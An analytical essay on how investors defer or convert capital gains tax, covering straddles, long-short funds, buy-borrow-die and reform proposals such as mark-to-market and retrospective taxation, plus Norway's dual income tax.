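A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something on a later date at a price set now. Suppose an investor in 1980 has a short-term gain of $100,000 on shares and pays the top rate on investment income, then 70 percent. In June the investor agrees to buy 100,000 ounces of silver for delivery the following March and to sell 100,000 ounces for delivery that May. The different delivery months keep the two contracts separate, but March and May silver prices move almost in step, so the pair carries little risk.

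Suppose silver rises by $1 an ounce by December. The contract to buy has gained $100,000 and the contract to sell has lost the same amount. Before the year ends, the investor closes the losing contract and replaces it with a contract to sell silver in July, which keeps the hedge in place. The loss cancels the gain on the shares and saves $70,000 in tax. In January the investor closes the remaining contracts and reports a $100,000 gain on the next year's return. If silver had fallen, the contract to buy would have lost money, and the investor would have closed that one in December.

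Before tax, the investor has made nothing and has paid commissions. The Treasury has in effect lent the investor $70,000 for a year, which is worth $7,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent. Another straddle can extend the loan.

The trade could also convert income into long-term gain, which was taxed at a top rate of 28 percent. A gain on a contract to buy counted as long-term after six months. In the example, the contract qualifies by January, so the eventual tax is $28,000 instead of $70,000. When silver fell, the gain came from the contract to sell, and the law treated that gain as short-term however long the investor had held the contract. Investors could therefore count on deferral and had a roughly even chance of conversion.

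The wash-sale rule (section 1091 of the tax code) did not prevent any of this. It applies to purchases within 30 days before or after a sale, but covers only "shares of stock or securities" (Counsel Stack, *Loss from wash sales of stock or securities*), and a silver contract is neither. The cap on deducting capital losses from wages did not matter either, because the investor was using the loss to offset a capital gain.

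### The right to choose the year

George Constantinides's *Capital Market Equilibrium with Personal Tax* (1983) explains why such trades are valuable. Under the realization rule, a shareholder can realize losses at once and put off gains. Constantinides calls this a timing option and finds that it makes up a large fraction of the total benefit of owning a share.

Suppose a share bought for $100 has fallen to $80 and the tax rate is 20 percent. The owner sells it, buys it back and saves $4 in tax on other gains. The share's cost for tax purposes is now $80 instead of $100, so the tax on a later sale will be $4 higher. If that sale is ten years away and the $4 saving earns 5 percent a year after tax, the saving grows to $6.52, leaving the owner $2.52 better off than someone who did nothing. In general, the benefit is *t*(*B* − *P*)(*R*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1), where *t* is the tax rate, *B* the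 original tax cost, *P* the current price, *R* one plus the after-tax interest rate and *n* the number of years until the later sale. The benefit is positive whenever the share is below its tax cost and interest rates are above zero.

The owner of a share that has risen does better to wait before selling. Constantinides's *Optimal Stock Trading with Personal Taxes* (1983), the working-paper version of a 1984 article, gives a formula for the value of waiting. Suppose an owner paid $100 for a share that is now worth $125, and its price each year either rises by 25 percent or falls by 20 percent. Selling now would leave the owner $120 after a 20 percent tax on the gain. With after-tax interest at 5 percent, the unsold share is worth $121.80 to the owner under the formula. The option to wait reduces the burden of the tax from $5 to $3.20, because the owner may not have to pay for many years and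 a fall in the price could erase the gain first.

Stiglitz's immediate realization method relies on the option to take losses short-term and gains long-term. Constantinides found this option substantially more valuable, especially for volatile shares. He simulated three active trading policies on New York and American exchange shares from 1962 to 1977, and the optimal one far outperformed buying and holding. The benefit was still large when he assumed that long-term gains offset short-term losses dollar for dollar. The simulations show what a careful planner could have earned, but most investors in the brokerage data that Kancherla and Tazhitdinova studied did not come close to this kind of planning.

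The option also depends on having gains to offset. Constantinides noted that an investor who carries forward more losses than they can ever deduct under the annual limit faces a marginal tax rate of zero on gains, and can ignore the tax when trading.

An investor who simply owns a share has a loss to deduct only if the price falls, whereas Stiglitz's hedged investor has one after almost any price change. Kühn (2018), in *How local in time is the no-arbitrage property under capital gains taxes?*, notes that theorists often rule out this trade by assuming that nobody can sell short. Anyone with a futures account could make the same trade with a commodity straddle.

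### A repair for futures and a patch for the rest

Section 1256, enacted in 1981, marks regulated futures contracts to market, which means it taxes the change in their value each year, whether or not the owner sells them. It treats every open contract as sold for its market value on the last business day of the year. In the silver example, the $100,000 gain on the March contract would offset the $100,000 loss on the May contract in the same year, so the investor would owe $70,000 on the shares. The tax authority would not need to detect the straddle or prove that it existed.

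The usual objections to mark-to-market taxation are weak for futures. An exchange sets a price for each contract every trading day and moves cash from losers to winners, so an investor with a gain has an official valuation and has already received the money. Congress exempted businesses that use futures to hedge their ordinary operations, such as grain merchants, and later extended mark-to-market taxation to some currency contracts and options.

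Under section 1256, Congress treated 60 percent of any gain or loss as long-term and 40 percent as short-term, regardless of how long the investor had held the contract. With top rates of 50 percent on ordinary income and 20 percent on long-term gains, the blended top rate was 32 percent. Section 1256 ended deferral for these contracts but taxed them at a lower rate than ordinary income, a difference that later investors could exploit.

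For other hedged positions, Congress kept the realization rule and postponed the loss. Under section 1092, an investor can deduct a loss only to the extent that it exceeds the unrecognized gain on "offsetting positions". If an investor closes one side of a hedge at a loss of $100,000 while the other side has an unrealized gain of $95,000, only $5,000 is deductible that year. The rest carries over to the next year.

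This removes most of the benefit of a simple straddle, but it requires deciding which positions offset each other. The basic legal test is whether one position substantially reduces the risk of holding another. Anderson's report describes how regulations issued in January 1985 applied wash-sale and short-sale principles to straddles. The regulations also created two special elections for straddles that combine a section 1256 contract with some other position. These mixed straddles were a problem because the law now taxed one side every year and the other only on sale.

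Section 1092 also left out corporate shares at first, and Congress narrowed this exception in stages. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 965* discusses a proposal in the Clinton administration's budget for fiscal 2001 to repeal what remained of it. Under the same package, some debts linked to the value of property the borrower owned would have counted as one side of a straddle. The package would also have added a loss on a straddle to the tax cost of the offsetting positions, starting with those that had the largest unrealized gains. In 2004 Congress extended the rule to actively traded shares, but only if the investor offsets them with a position in the same shares or in "substantially similar or related property".

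There is little direct evidence of what the 1981 rules achieved. Investors holding two regulated futures cannot postpone a gain, because it counts every year. For shares, Auerbach and colleagues found a high proportion of short sellers and option traders at the loss limit, which is weak evidence that the exception mattered. But these people may also plan more carefully in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule.

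### Shares and the constructive-sale rule

Until 1997, shareholders could also lock in a gain without paying tax on it. Suppose a founder's shares cost $100,000 and are now worth $1 million. The founder borrows identical shares and sells them, a technique known as shorting against the box. The short sale offsets any later change in the value of the founder's own shares, so the founder has locked in the $1 million and can obtain much of it in cash without selling the original shares. In an example from *How Short Sales Circumvent the Capital Gains Tax System* (2017), this kind of trade and an ordinary sale both produce a gain of 50 per share and a tax of 5, but the short seller gets the cash one period before the tax is due.

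Section 1259 treats such a hedge as a sale on the day the owner sets it up, so the founder would owe tax on $900,000 straight away. The rule is a patch, because an owner who does not hedge can still defer the gain. It also applies only when the hedge removes nearly all the risk of loss and the chance of further gain. The founder could instead use options to protect against a price below $900,000 while giving up any rise above $1.2 million, and would normally owe no tax until the sale. Selling short a competitor's shares would also normally fall outside the rule, even if the two companies' share prices moved closely together.

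| Rule | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wash sales, section 1091 (1921) | Denies a loss if the investor buys the same security within 30 days either side of the sale | Similar but not identical securities, and commodity futures |
| Marking to market, section 1256 (1981) | Taxes regulated futures and some other contracts every year | Assets outside the list, and the gap between the 60/40 rate and the ordinary rate |
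| Straddles, section 1092 (1981) | Postpones a loss while an offsetting position has an unrealized gain | Positions that the law does not count as offsetting |
| Constructive sales, section 1259 (1997) | Taxes a gain when the owner hedges away nearly all the risk | Partial hedges, and hedges with different shares |

All three patches apply only when particular assets closely match each other. An investor with a few hundred different shares can hedge most of the portfolio's market risk without creating such a match.

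### How a long-short fund produces losses

Since the early 2020s, asset managers have sold this kind of hedging to wealthy clients as tax-aware long-short investing. For example, a client hands over $1 million of shares as collateral. The manager uses it to buy another $1.5 million of shares and sell short $1.5 million of shares in other companies. The client is now $2.5 million long and $1.5 million short, so the exposure to the whole market is still about $1 million.

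If every share rises by 10 percent over the year, the long positions gain $250,000 and the short positions lose $150,000. The client has made $100,000, the same as from holding only the original shares. The manager closes the losing short positions, opens new ones in comparable companies and keeps the long positions, so the client has a $150,000 loss to report. If the client has recently sold a business at a large gain, the loss saves $35,700 at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains. But the client's unrealized gains are now $250,000 instead of $100,000, which adds the same $35,700 to the future tax bill.

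An ordinary portfolio can also produce losses, but if the market keeps rising it produces fewer each year, because most of the shares end up well above their purchase price. Short positions lose money when prices rise, so a long-short portfolio has losses to realize whether the market rises or falls. In practice the shares do not all move together, so both the long and short sides produce losses.

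The older rules hardly affect the trade. The manager avoids a wash sale by replacing each losing position with one in a different company, a method that Constantinides considered safer than waiting 30 days. Section 1092 would postpone the losses if the long and short positions were in the same or closely related property, but a long position in one bank and a short position in another normally do not qualify. Section 1259 is narrower still, and section 1256 does not cover ordinary shares. The $3,000 limit matters little because the typical client has large capital gains to offset.

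Stiglitz relied on the same weakness when he suggested hedging one basket of 25 shares with another. The law compares individual positions, whereas much of the risk cancels only across the whole portfolio. A long-short fund is still riskier than a silver straddle. If the extra long positions in the example do 4 percentage points worse than the short ones, the client loses $60,000, far more than the tax postponed in that year. This risk is a friction, but it also makes the strategy easier to defend as a genuine investment.

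### The size of the business and who benefits

The strategies had become a large business by 2026. *避税Alpha* (龙), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg, puts the total clients have invested above $150 billion, with about $1 billion arriving each week. *Perder a propósito* (Moreno Mendieta, 2026) put it at more than $200 billion in September. The largest promoter is AQR Capital Management, an American hedge fund firm whose assets in these strategies grew from $3 billion to nearly $70 billion in three years, according to the Bloomberg figures. None of these figures measures how much tax the Treasury has lost.

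AQR's research finds that the tax benefit comes mostly from deferring gains. Elm Wealth, an investment manager, estimated in 2026 that the costs outweigh the benefit for many holders. Both firms have a commercial interest, since AQR sells the strategies and Elm competes for wealthy clients with a different approach. The two findings are compatible, because a client has to defer a tax bill for a long time before the benefit covers the costs of an expensive portfolio.

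Suppose the portfolio in the example produces the same $150,000 loss every year, and that fees and borrowing cost $15,000 a year more than an index fund. After ten years the client has paid $150,000 in extra costs and postponed $357,000 of tax. If the postponed tax earned 5 percent a year after tax, it would have earned about $80,000, ignoring compounding. A client who then sold everything and paid the postponed tax would have lost about $70,000 by using the strategy. A client who died holding the portfolio would have gained about $287,000, because step-up at death would cancel the postponed tax.

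The result depends heavily on the assumed cost and on the manager's skill in choosing shares, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also assumes that the client has enough gains each year to use the losses. Still, it suggests that the strategy best suits older owners with large gains who do not expect to sell the portfolio. Younger clients may find it hard to leave, because unwinding the extra positions means realizing the gains that the manager has spent years deferring.

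### The Treasury's response in 2026

In July 2026 the US Treasury warned that some tax strategies Wall Street was promoting might be "too good to be true" (Mider 2026, *Treasury flags concern over 'potentially abusive' tax trades*). Formal guidance followed at the end of September. Notice 2026-62 described a range of fund strategies as potentially abusive, and Revenue Ruling 2026-20 challenged one specific transaction.

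Much of the attention has gone to a more aggressive product that reduces tax on ordinary income. *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) links the September action to a strategy of this type popularized by AQR. AQR's Delphi Plus fund uses derivatives to produce ordinary losses, which clients can deduct from their salaries. According to HedgeCo Insights' *AQR's $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026), the fund more than doubled its assets in the first nine months of the year. AQR says it designs its strategies primarily to earn investment returns and builds in tax efficiency.

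The notice describes several ways to obtain such losses. In one, an investor opens offsetting currency forwards, which are private agreements to exchange currencies at a later date. Gains and losses on them are normally ordinary, but the investor can elect capital treatment for a contract on the day it begins. By waiting a few hours, the investor can see which contract is gaining and make the election only for that one. If the gain and the loss are each $100,000, the ordinary loss saves a top earner $37,000. The capital gain is taxed at a lower rate, or not at all if capital losses from a long-short portfolio offset it.

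Another technique uses swaps, in which two parties exchange payments linked to different prices or rates. Regular payments on a swap are ordinary income or deductions, but a payment for ending the swap early can be a capital gain. An investor can therefore end the winning swaps early and let the losing ones run. A third technique pairs a currency forward with an offsetting futures contract, so that gains or losses are ordinary on one side and capital on the other. This exploits the kind of mismatch that section 1256 left in place in 1981. Marking the futures contract to market prevents the investor from postponing the gain, but the gain is still taxed at a different rate from ordinary income.

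All three trades rely on conversion. The larger business of deferring gains on shares uses none of them, so a rule confined to these trades would not affect most of AQR's $70 billion. The notice does not change the law, but according to HedgeCo Insights it asked for comments by October 28 and warned that future guidance could apply retroactively. Industry lawyers have replied that rewriting the tax treatment of derivatives could affect the wider swaps market. Investors do not seem alarmed so far. AQR has introduced a new class of shares in Delphi Plus with a performance fee of 25 percent, above its previous maximum of 20 percent.

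The revenue ruling concerns a way to diversify without a taxable sale. An investor contributes a portfolio of appreciated shares to an exchange-traded fund, relying on a rule that lets people transfer property to a company they control without paying tax. The fund then hands those shares to a bank or broker that had earlier supplied cash or other securities, which funds can do without realizing a gain. The investor then owns part of a materially different portfolio and has paid no tax. Under the ruling, if these steps follow a single plan, the investor has in substance swapped the old shares for new ones and owes tax on the gain.

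Speck (2026), in *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, judges the ruling thin on law but clear on policy. The ruling rests on court decisions that look past the form of a transaction, and later decisions in that line depend closely on the facts. Speck expects planners to adjust the timing of the steps and avoid formal commitments. The notice already leaves open how to treat investors who contribute assets that suit the fund's strategy and that the fund intends to keep. It also mentions box spreads, which are sets of options with a fixed payoff, meant to earn interest-like returns without yearly taxable income. They closely resemble the safe asset that Stiglitz built in 1983 from a share and two options.

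Marking listed shares and short sales to market would end deferral in the long-short strategy. The client in the example would report the real profit of $100,000 instead of a loss of $150,000, whichever companies the manager had chosen. The valuation and cash problems that arise with family firms and farmland are small here, since the prices are public and the owner can sell a few shares to pay the tax. Kühn points out that the alternative, collecting the tax at sale with interest, could leave an owner owing more than the shares are then worth. A more serious difficulty with annual taxation is that if the law taxed gains on listed companies every year and gains on private ones only at sale, founders would have a new reason to keep their companies off the stock exchange.

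## Borrowing against gains that are never taxed

Clients of a long-short fund pay a manager to postpone tax, but an owner whose fortune is in one rising asset can postpone it just by not selling. The strategy popularly called "buy, borrow, die" relies on this. The owner buys assets that grow in value but pay out little taxable income, borrows against them to cover living costs, and leaves them to heirs. *A New Understanding of Tax* (McCaffery 2005) gave an early account of the strategy under the heading "Tax Planning 101".

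The first step relies on the realization rule, the second on the rule that borrowed money is not income, and the third on step-up at death. In an example from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Is Stepped-Up Basis on Capital Gains*, June paid $100,000 for shares that are worth $200,000 when she dies. Mark inherits them and can sell them for $200,000 without reporting a gain.

### What holding is worth

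Suppose $100 grows at 7 percent a year for 30 years and the tax rate is 20 percent. If the law taxes the growth every year, the owner earns 5.6 percent after tax and ends up with $513. If it taxes the gain only on sale, the investment grows to $761, and the owner pays $132 in tax and keeps $629. If the owner dies without selling, the heirs receive the whole $761. Deferral is therefore worth $116, and step-up another $132.

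Deferral takes many years to become valuable. After ten years, an investor would have $172 if taxed yearly and $177 if taxed on sale. Fox and Liscow (2024), in *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes*, note that gains reported in 2014 and 2015 had built up over about eight years on average, though most gains have no reported holding period. They calculate that at a 3 percent interest rate, eight years of deferral lowers a 20 percent tax rate to the equivalent of 18.4 percent.

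Step-up also gives older owners a strong reason to keep assets they would otherwise sell. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Capital Gains Taxation and Deferral* (2022) describes step-up as especially useful to wealthy investors who have other money to live on and plan to leave assets to their children.

### What a loan adds and what it costs

Borrowing lets the owner spend some of the gain without selling, though it adds nothing to the $761. Suppose the owner wants $100 in cash after 20 years, when the investment is worth $387, and will die ten years later. To get $100 after tax, the owner would have to sell shares worth $117.40. The owner could instead borrow $100, add the interest to the debt each year, and let the heirs repay it by selling shares with a stepped-up tax cost.

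If the loan costs 7 percent, the same rate the shares earn, the debt is $197 at death. The shares the owner would have sold have grown to $231, so the heirs are $34 better off, which is the $17 of avoided tax with ten years of growth. The owner gets no deduction for interest on money spent on living costs, unlike the investor in Stiglitz's indebtedness method, who used the deduction to shelter a wage from tax.

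Interest rates on loans to rich people vary widely. Fox and Liscow cite research that puts the cheapest loans against listed shares at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above the rates banks charge each other. When Elon Musk arranged $12 billion of loans against Tesla shares to buy Twitter, he agreed to pay 3 points above the benchmark. Fox and Liscow also found a large bank advertising its richest clients rates about 3 points above the yield on one-year Treasury debt, when that yield was close to 4 percent.

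The safe rate is a fairer benchmark for such a loan than the 7 percent return on shares, which makes the loan look too attractive because the debt is certain and the return is not. The tax on a sale is paid once, whereas the loan's premium over the safe rate accumulates every year. In the example, a premium of 3 percentage points costs more than the tax after less than six years, and a premium of 1 point does so after about 17. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing has more tax to avoid, so the 3-point loan could stay cheaper than the tax for longer, perhaps nine or ten years at a tax rate of 23.8 percent.

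Borrowing therefore suits people who can borrow very cheaply or who do not expect to live long. It also carries a risk that selling does not. If the share price falls far enough, the lender can demand more collateral or sell the shares, and a forced sale triggers the tax the loan was meant to avoid.

### How much the rich borrow

Fox and Liscow measured the use of this strategy with the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which deliberately includes many rich households. The 2022 survey covered 4,595 households, 256 of them with more than $62 million. The richest 1 percent, households with more than about $14 million, had $23 trillion of unrealized gains and owed $1.02 trillion. Their new borrowing that year was $62 billion.

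The survey leaves out the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list, so Fox and Liscow estimated figures for them from other data. Economic income here means income reported for tax plus new unrealized gains, which is somewhat narrower than Haig-Simons income.

| Wealth group | Share of economic income in the tax base | Income tax as a share of economic income | New borrowing as a share of economic income |
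|---|---|---|---|
| 50th to 90th percentile | 87% | 9.9% | not compared here |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 67% | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Top 0.1 percent, without the *Forbes* 400 | 50% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| *Forbes* 400 | 48% | 9.6% | under 2% |

(The first two columns of figures are averages for 2004–2022. The survey-based borrowing figures are for 2022.)

New unrealized gains made up about 40 percent of the top 1 percent's economic income, compared with about 2 percent for new borrowing. A little under half of this group's wealth consists of unrealized gains, so if its members had sold average assets instead of taking out $62 billion of loans, they would have realized about $30 billion in gains, roughly one-fortieth of their new untaxed gains. Nearly all the rest went untaxed simply because the owners kept their assets, and Fox and Liscow suggest "buy, save, die" as a more accurate name than "buy,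 borrow, die."

Most rich households don't need to borrow, because their taxable income from salaries, businesses, dividends and asset sales exceeds what they spend. Only about 15 percent of households in the top 1 percent spent more than their taxable income. More than half owed less than 0.1 percent of their wealth, and about 15 percent owed more than 5 percent of it. Two-thirds of the group's debt was home mortgages. Debt also did not rise relative to wealth as people aged, which it would if they were rolling over loans until death.

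The survey probably misses some borrowing. Tax returns for estates above $50 million show debts of 4.2 percent of assets, while comparable older people in the survey owed less than 1 percent. Planning shortly before death can reduce the assets an estate reports, which explains some of the difference. The survey also omits loans taken by a partnership that passes the cash to its owner. Fox and Liscow added a deliberately high estimate of these loans, which roughly doubled the debt of the top 0.1 percent, to about 5 percent of their unrealized gains. Their estimates of new gains are also rough, since they apply each group's long-run growth rate instead of following individual households. But new gains are 20 to 40 times new borrowing, so errors of this size would not make borrowing the larger of the two.

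Averages can also hide a few very large borrowers, such as Musk and the Oracle founder Larry Ellison, who have each borrowed billions against their shares. The practice is uncommon among chief executives in general. In one dataset that Fox and Liscow cite, chief executives pledged shares for loans in only about 4 percent of company-years.

### Taxing the loan

Before publishing these estimates, Fox and Liscow (2024) proposed in *No More Tax-Free Lunch for Billionaires* to tax the very rich when they borrow against appreciated assets. In a Tax Notes interview, Liscow gave the example of a billionaire who borrows $10 billion against assets that cost $1 billion and pays tax on the $9 billion difference. At the top rate of 23.8 percent, the tax would be about $2.1 billion. The assets' cost for tax purposes would then have to rise by $9 billion so that the owner would not be taxed again on the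 same gain when selling.

Taxing loans taken against shares that have risen in value would be only a partial fix. A loan does not make the borrower richer, because the debt cancels out the cash, so it would not be taxed even under a perfect income tax. The income that escaped tax was the earlier growth in the shares. An owner who lives on dividends, as most rich people do, would still escape tax on that growth. The rule would also have to cover loans made through partnerships, or owners would borrow that way instead.

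An excise tax on loans against unrealized gains would raise little compared with the gains themselves. Arnold Ventures' *Imposing an excise tax on buy-borrow-die transactions* quotes Budget Lab at Yale estimates of $102 billion to $147 billion for different versions of the tax, and $100 billion for an 8 percent tax analysed by the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Tax Foundation. If these totals cover ten years, as American revenue estimates usually do, the tax would raise $10–15 billion a year. By Fox and Liscow's figures, the top 1 percent accrue more than $1 trillion in new unrealized gains each year.

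Heath (2024), in *Taxing "Borrow" in "Buy/Borrow/Die"*, defends treating a loan as a sale as a second-best measure, given the objections to wealth taxes, yearly taxation and the repeal of step-up. The idea has had more political attention than most. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego announced the ROBINHOOD Act, which specifically targets the borrowing step (*Gallego Introduces Legislation to Crack Down on Billionaire Tax Loophole*), and Representative Dan Goldman proposed a similar measure. California Governor Gavin Newsom also called for closing the loophole, while opposing a state tax on billionaires' wealth (CBS News, *Gavin Newsom wants to ban the "buy, borrow, die" tax strategy*).

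McCaffery preferred to replace the income tax with a progressive tax on spending. Such a tax would apply to the money spent on a yacht whether it came from a salary, a sale or a loan. But Fox and Liscow found that the rich already report more income than they spend, so a spending tax would have a smaller base among the rich than the present income tax.

By June 2026, Fox and Liscow had changed their priorities. In *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, they still saw merit in a loan tax but wanted to raise rates on already taxable income first, since about 60 percent of the top 1 percent's economic income is in the tax base. They argued that an increase of even a few percentage points would raise hundreds of billions of dollars after allowing for changes in behaviour. Higher rates may well be the quickest way to raise money, but they make the mismatch larger. In the 30-year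 example, holding until death beats yearly taxation by $248 at a 20 percent rate and by $341 at 30 percent. Higher rates on sales would work better alongside a reform of step-up, which Fox and Liscow also support.

### Taxing gains at death

There are two main ways to end step-up. The first is carryover basis, in which heirs take over the original owner's tax cost. Mark would inherit June's shares at $100,000 and owe tax on a $100,000 gain if he sold them for $200,000. The second is to treat death as a sale, so June's estate would pay the tax at once. Other rich countries have used each approach, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model.

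Under carryover basis, a family doesn't have to sell a business to pay a tax bill at death, but Mark can keep deferring the tax and borrow against the shares himself. He may also struggle to find out what June paid for them. Treating death as a sale would make the tax due at death at the latest, so a loan could no longer turn deferral into permanent exemption. The family in the 30-year example would keep $629 instead of $761, but would still gain $116 from deferral.

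A higher tax rate at death could recover that too. The Tax Policy Center (2025) published a proposal to tax unrealized gains at death more heavily than gains realized during life. Owners would then have a reason to sell well before they died, and the authorities would need to appraise each asset only once. But any single rate would be too high for recent purchases or too low for old ones. In the example, matching a 20 percent yearly tax on gains would take a rate at death of 37.6 percent for an asset held 30 years, but only 25.1 percent for one held ten.

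### Taxing gains every year

Yearly mark-to-market taxation, which already applies to regulated futures, would deal with both deferral and step-up. Auerbach simulated a household that saves and chooses between a safe and a risky asset over three periods. When the tax on gains moved from the time of sale to every year, with revenue unchanged, the household saved less but was better off by 1.0 to 1.7 percent of its initial wealth, because it no longer kept assets just to avoid tax.

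The Biden administration proposed a minimum tax that would count unrealized gains for people with more than $100 million, and Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign endorsed it. *Closing the billionaire borrowing loophole would strengthen the progressivity*, published by Equitable Growth, cites an estimate that these roughly 64,000 households held $8.5 trillion in unrealized gains. The proposal let owners pay in instalments. For assets that do not trade, it replaced yearly payments with a deferral charge. The Tax Foundation objected that these arrangements would create new tax planning opportunities and disputes over value, and that counting wealth net of debt could encourage people to borrow more.

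Fox and Liscow found that private businesses are the largest source of unrealized gains among the top 1 percent, so the treatment of untraded assets matters a great deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* describes a common compromise, which taxes traded assets every year and adds a charge for past deferral when owners sell assets that are hard to value.

A wealth tax has the same valuation problem, although it falls on the whole value of an asset and not just the gain. In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time 5 percent tax on most of billionaires' wealth (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026). They also approved a measure that makes such taxes much harder to pass in future, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

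### Charging for the delay at sale

Retrospective taxation collects the tax when an asset is sold, with a charge for the delay. William Vickrey's 1939 version added interest to the tax on each year's gain, so the tax authorities would still have needed to know when the asset's value rose.

Auerbach found a way around this in 1991. His formula uses the sale price *A*, the number of years the asset was held *s*, the tax rate *t* and the safe interest rate *r*, but not the purchase price. It treats the asset as if it had grown at the safe rate throughout. At *u* years before the sale, the asset would have been worth *A*e<sup>−*ru*</sup>. Its income over a short interval d*u* would have been *rA*e<sup>−*ru*</sup>d*u*, and the tax on that income *trA*e<sup>−*ru*</sup>d*u*.

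The owner pays this tax at the sale instead, with interest at the after-tax rate (1 − *t*)*r*, which multiplies it by e<sup>(1−*t*)*ru*</sup>. The bill for that interval becomes *trA*e<sup>−*tru*</sup>d*u*. Adding up the bills for all *s* years gives

*T* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*s*</sup> *trA*e<sup>−*tru*</sup> d*u* = (1 − e<sup>−*trs*</sup>)*A*.

The seller keeps the fraction e<sup>−*trs*</sup> of the price. With a 20 percent tax and a safe rate of 4 percent, the seller keeps 92.3 percent after ten years, 85.2 percent after 20 and 78.7 percent after 30. Someone who sells after ten years and holds a new asset for 20 more keeps 0.923 × 0.852 of the final value, also 78.7 percent. Owners therefore gain no tax advantage by delaying a sale, whichever assets they hold, and no one has to value an asset until it is sold.

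The drawback of this simplicity is that the tax does not depend on the actual gain. An investor who pays $100 for shares and sells them for $60 after 30 years owes $12.80 on top of the loss. A founder whose $100 becomes $10,000 in ten years owes $769, when an ordinary tax on the sale would be $1,980. Auerbach's result concerns incentives before anyone knows how an investment will turn out, when the light tax on large successes balances the heavy tax on failures, with both valued at market prices. Voters who see the results are unlikely to find that persuasive, and the formula could give a large tax cut to founders who eventually sell.

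Land, in *Defeating Deferral*, uses the actual gain instead. Land sets the tax so that the investor's yearly after-tax return is the pre-tax return reduced by the tax rate *t*. If an asset bought for *B* grew at a steady rate *g* for *s* years, its price would be *A* = *B*e<sup>*gs*</sup>, and the investor should keep *B*e<sup>(1−*t*)*gs*</sup>. This equals *B*(*A*/*B*)<sup>1−*t*</sup>, which doesn't depend on the number of years. At a 20% tax rate, someone who doubles $100 keeps $174 whether it took two years or 20.

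| What happens to $100 | Kept under an ordinary tax on sale | Kept under yearly taxation, with steady growth | Kept under Auerbach's formula | Kept under Land's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows to $761 in 30 years | $629 | $513 | $599 | $507 |
| Falls to $60 in 30 years | $68.00 | $66.50 | $47.20 | $66.50 |
| Grows to $10,000 in 10 years | $8,020 | $4,645 | $9,231 | $3,981 |

(The tax rate is 20 percent and the safe rate 4 percent. The table assumes that the state refunds tax on losses. Both formulas compound continuously, which is why Land's figures differ from yearly taxation.)

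Land's tax comes much closer to yearly taxation and gives relief for losses. But it is not linear, so the tax on two investments can be higher when they are taxed separately than when they are taxed together. Suppose one $100 investment triples and another stays flat. The total tax is $59 if they are taxed separately, but $52 if they are taxed as a single investment that grew from $200 to $400. To solve this, Land applies the tax to the investor's whole portfolio, including debts and contracts such as swaps, which makes it considerably harder to administer than a formula for a single asset.

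The Roosevelt Institute's *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (January 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for retrospective taxation. Its Fair Share Tax would apply at sale, with an extra charge resembling interest for people who have held their assets a long time. Each taxpayer would have a lifetime exclusion of $15 million, and heirs would take over the original owner's tax cost. If they also took over the holding period, the charge would keep growing after the owner's death, and neither the family nor its lenders would gain from further delay. The exclusion opens a smaller gap by allowing arbitrage across taxpayers. A founder could give shares to several relatives so that each could use a separate $15 million exclusion, and the proposal needs its own rules on gifts to prevent this.

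## Wages taken as capital income in the Nordic countries

Between 1987 and 1993, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden adopted a dual income tax, which combines a low flat rate on income from capital with progressive rates on income from work. The reforms removed many differences in how kinds of capital income were taxed, but created a large difference between the taxation of capital and labour income. People who own the company they work for can exploit this difference by converting wages into capital income, because they decide whether the company pays them a salary or a dividend.

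### A low flat rate on capital

*Neutral Taxation of Shareholder Income* (Sørensen, 2005) describes the pure form of the dual income tax, in which the personal rate on capital income equals the corporate rate and shareholders get full relief for tax the company has already paid. Labour income bears the same basic rate plus a surtax on high earnings. Supporters argued that a small country cannot tax capital heavily without driving it abroad, that a common rate for companies and individuals leaves less room for tax arbitrage, and that legislators find it easier to keep a tax base broad when the rate is low.

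Norway's 1992 reform was the purest version of the dual income tax. Parliament cut the corporate rate almost in half, to 28 percent, and applied the same rate to personal capital income. It also abolished various special tax credits and brought depreciation allowances much closer to assets' actual loss of value. Pre-tax returns on business investment rose significantly afterwards. Sørensen attributes part of the rise to the reform, although the economy was also recovering.

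Norway taxed profit paid out as wages much more heavily than profit paid out as dividends. *Shifts in organizational form under a dual income tax system* (Thoresen and Alstadsæter 2008) lists the rates for 1999. Suppose an owner already paid the top rate on wages, 49.3 percent, and the company had another NOK 100,000 of profit to pay out (about $14,000 at the 2003 exchange rate). After setting aside money for the 14.1 percent payroll tax on the salary, the company could pay the owner NOK 87,600, of which the owner kept NOK 44,400. If the company paid a dividend instead, it first paid 28 percent in corporation tax, and the owner received the remaining NOK 72,000 tax-free, which was NOK 27,600 more than the owner kept from the salary. Some owners still took more salary than would minimize their tax, because wages also earn pension and social security rights.

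### Norway's two-thirds rule

The Norwegian parliament had foreseen the problem. Under a rule called the split model, the authorities divided the profit of an owner-run business into a return on capital and a reward for work, and taxed the reward for work as labour income even if the owner drew no salary. The model covered sole traders, partnerships, and companies in which people who worked there more than 300 hours a year held at least two thirds of the shares.

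The return on capital was a fixed percentage of the business's assets, 11 percent in 1999. Suppose a company with one owner and no other staff had assets of NOK 1 million and made a profit of NOK 800,000. NOK 110,000 of the profit counted as capital income and the remaining NOK 690,000 as labour income. The owner owed about NOK 110,600 in social security tax and surtax on the labour income, on top of the 28 percent tax on the whole profit.

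The split model was a patch that applied only to a defined group of owners. To leave that group, an owner had to place more than a third of the shares with "passive" shareholders, who did not work in the company. Giving the shares to a stranger would have cost the owner far more than the tax at stake. The company in the example had NOK 576,000 to distribute after corporation tax, and a third of that was NOK 192,000. A stranger might have paid a fair price, but would also have gained a say in the business.

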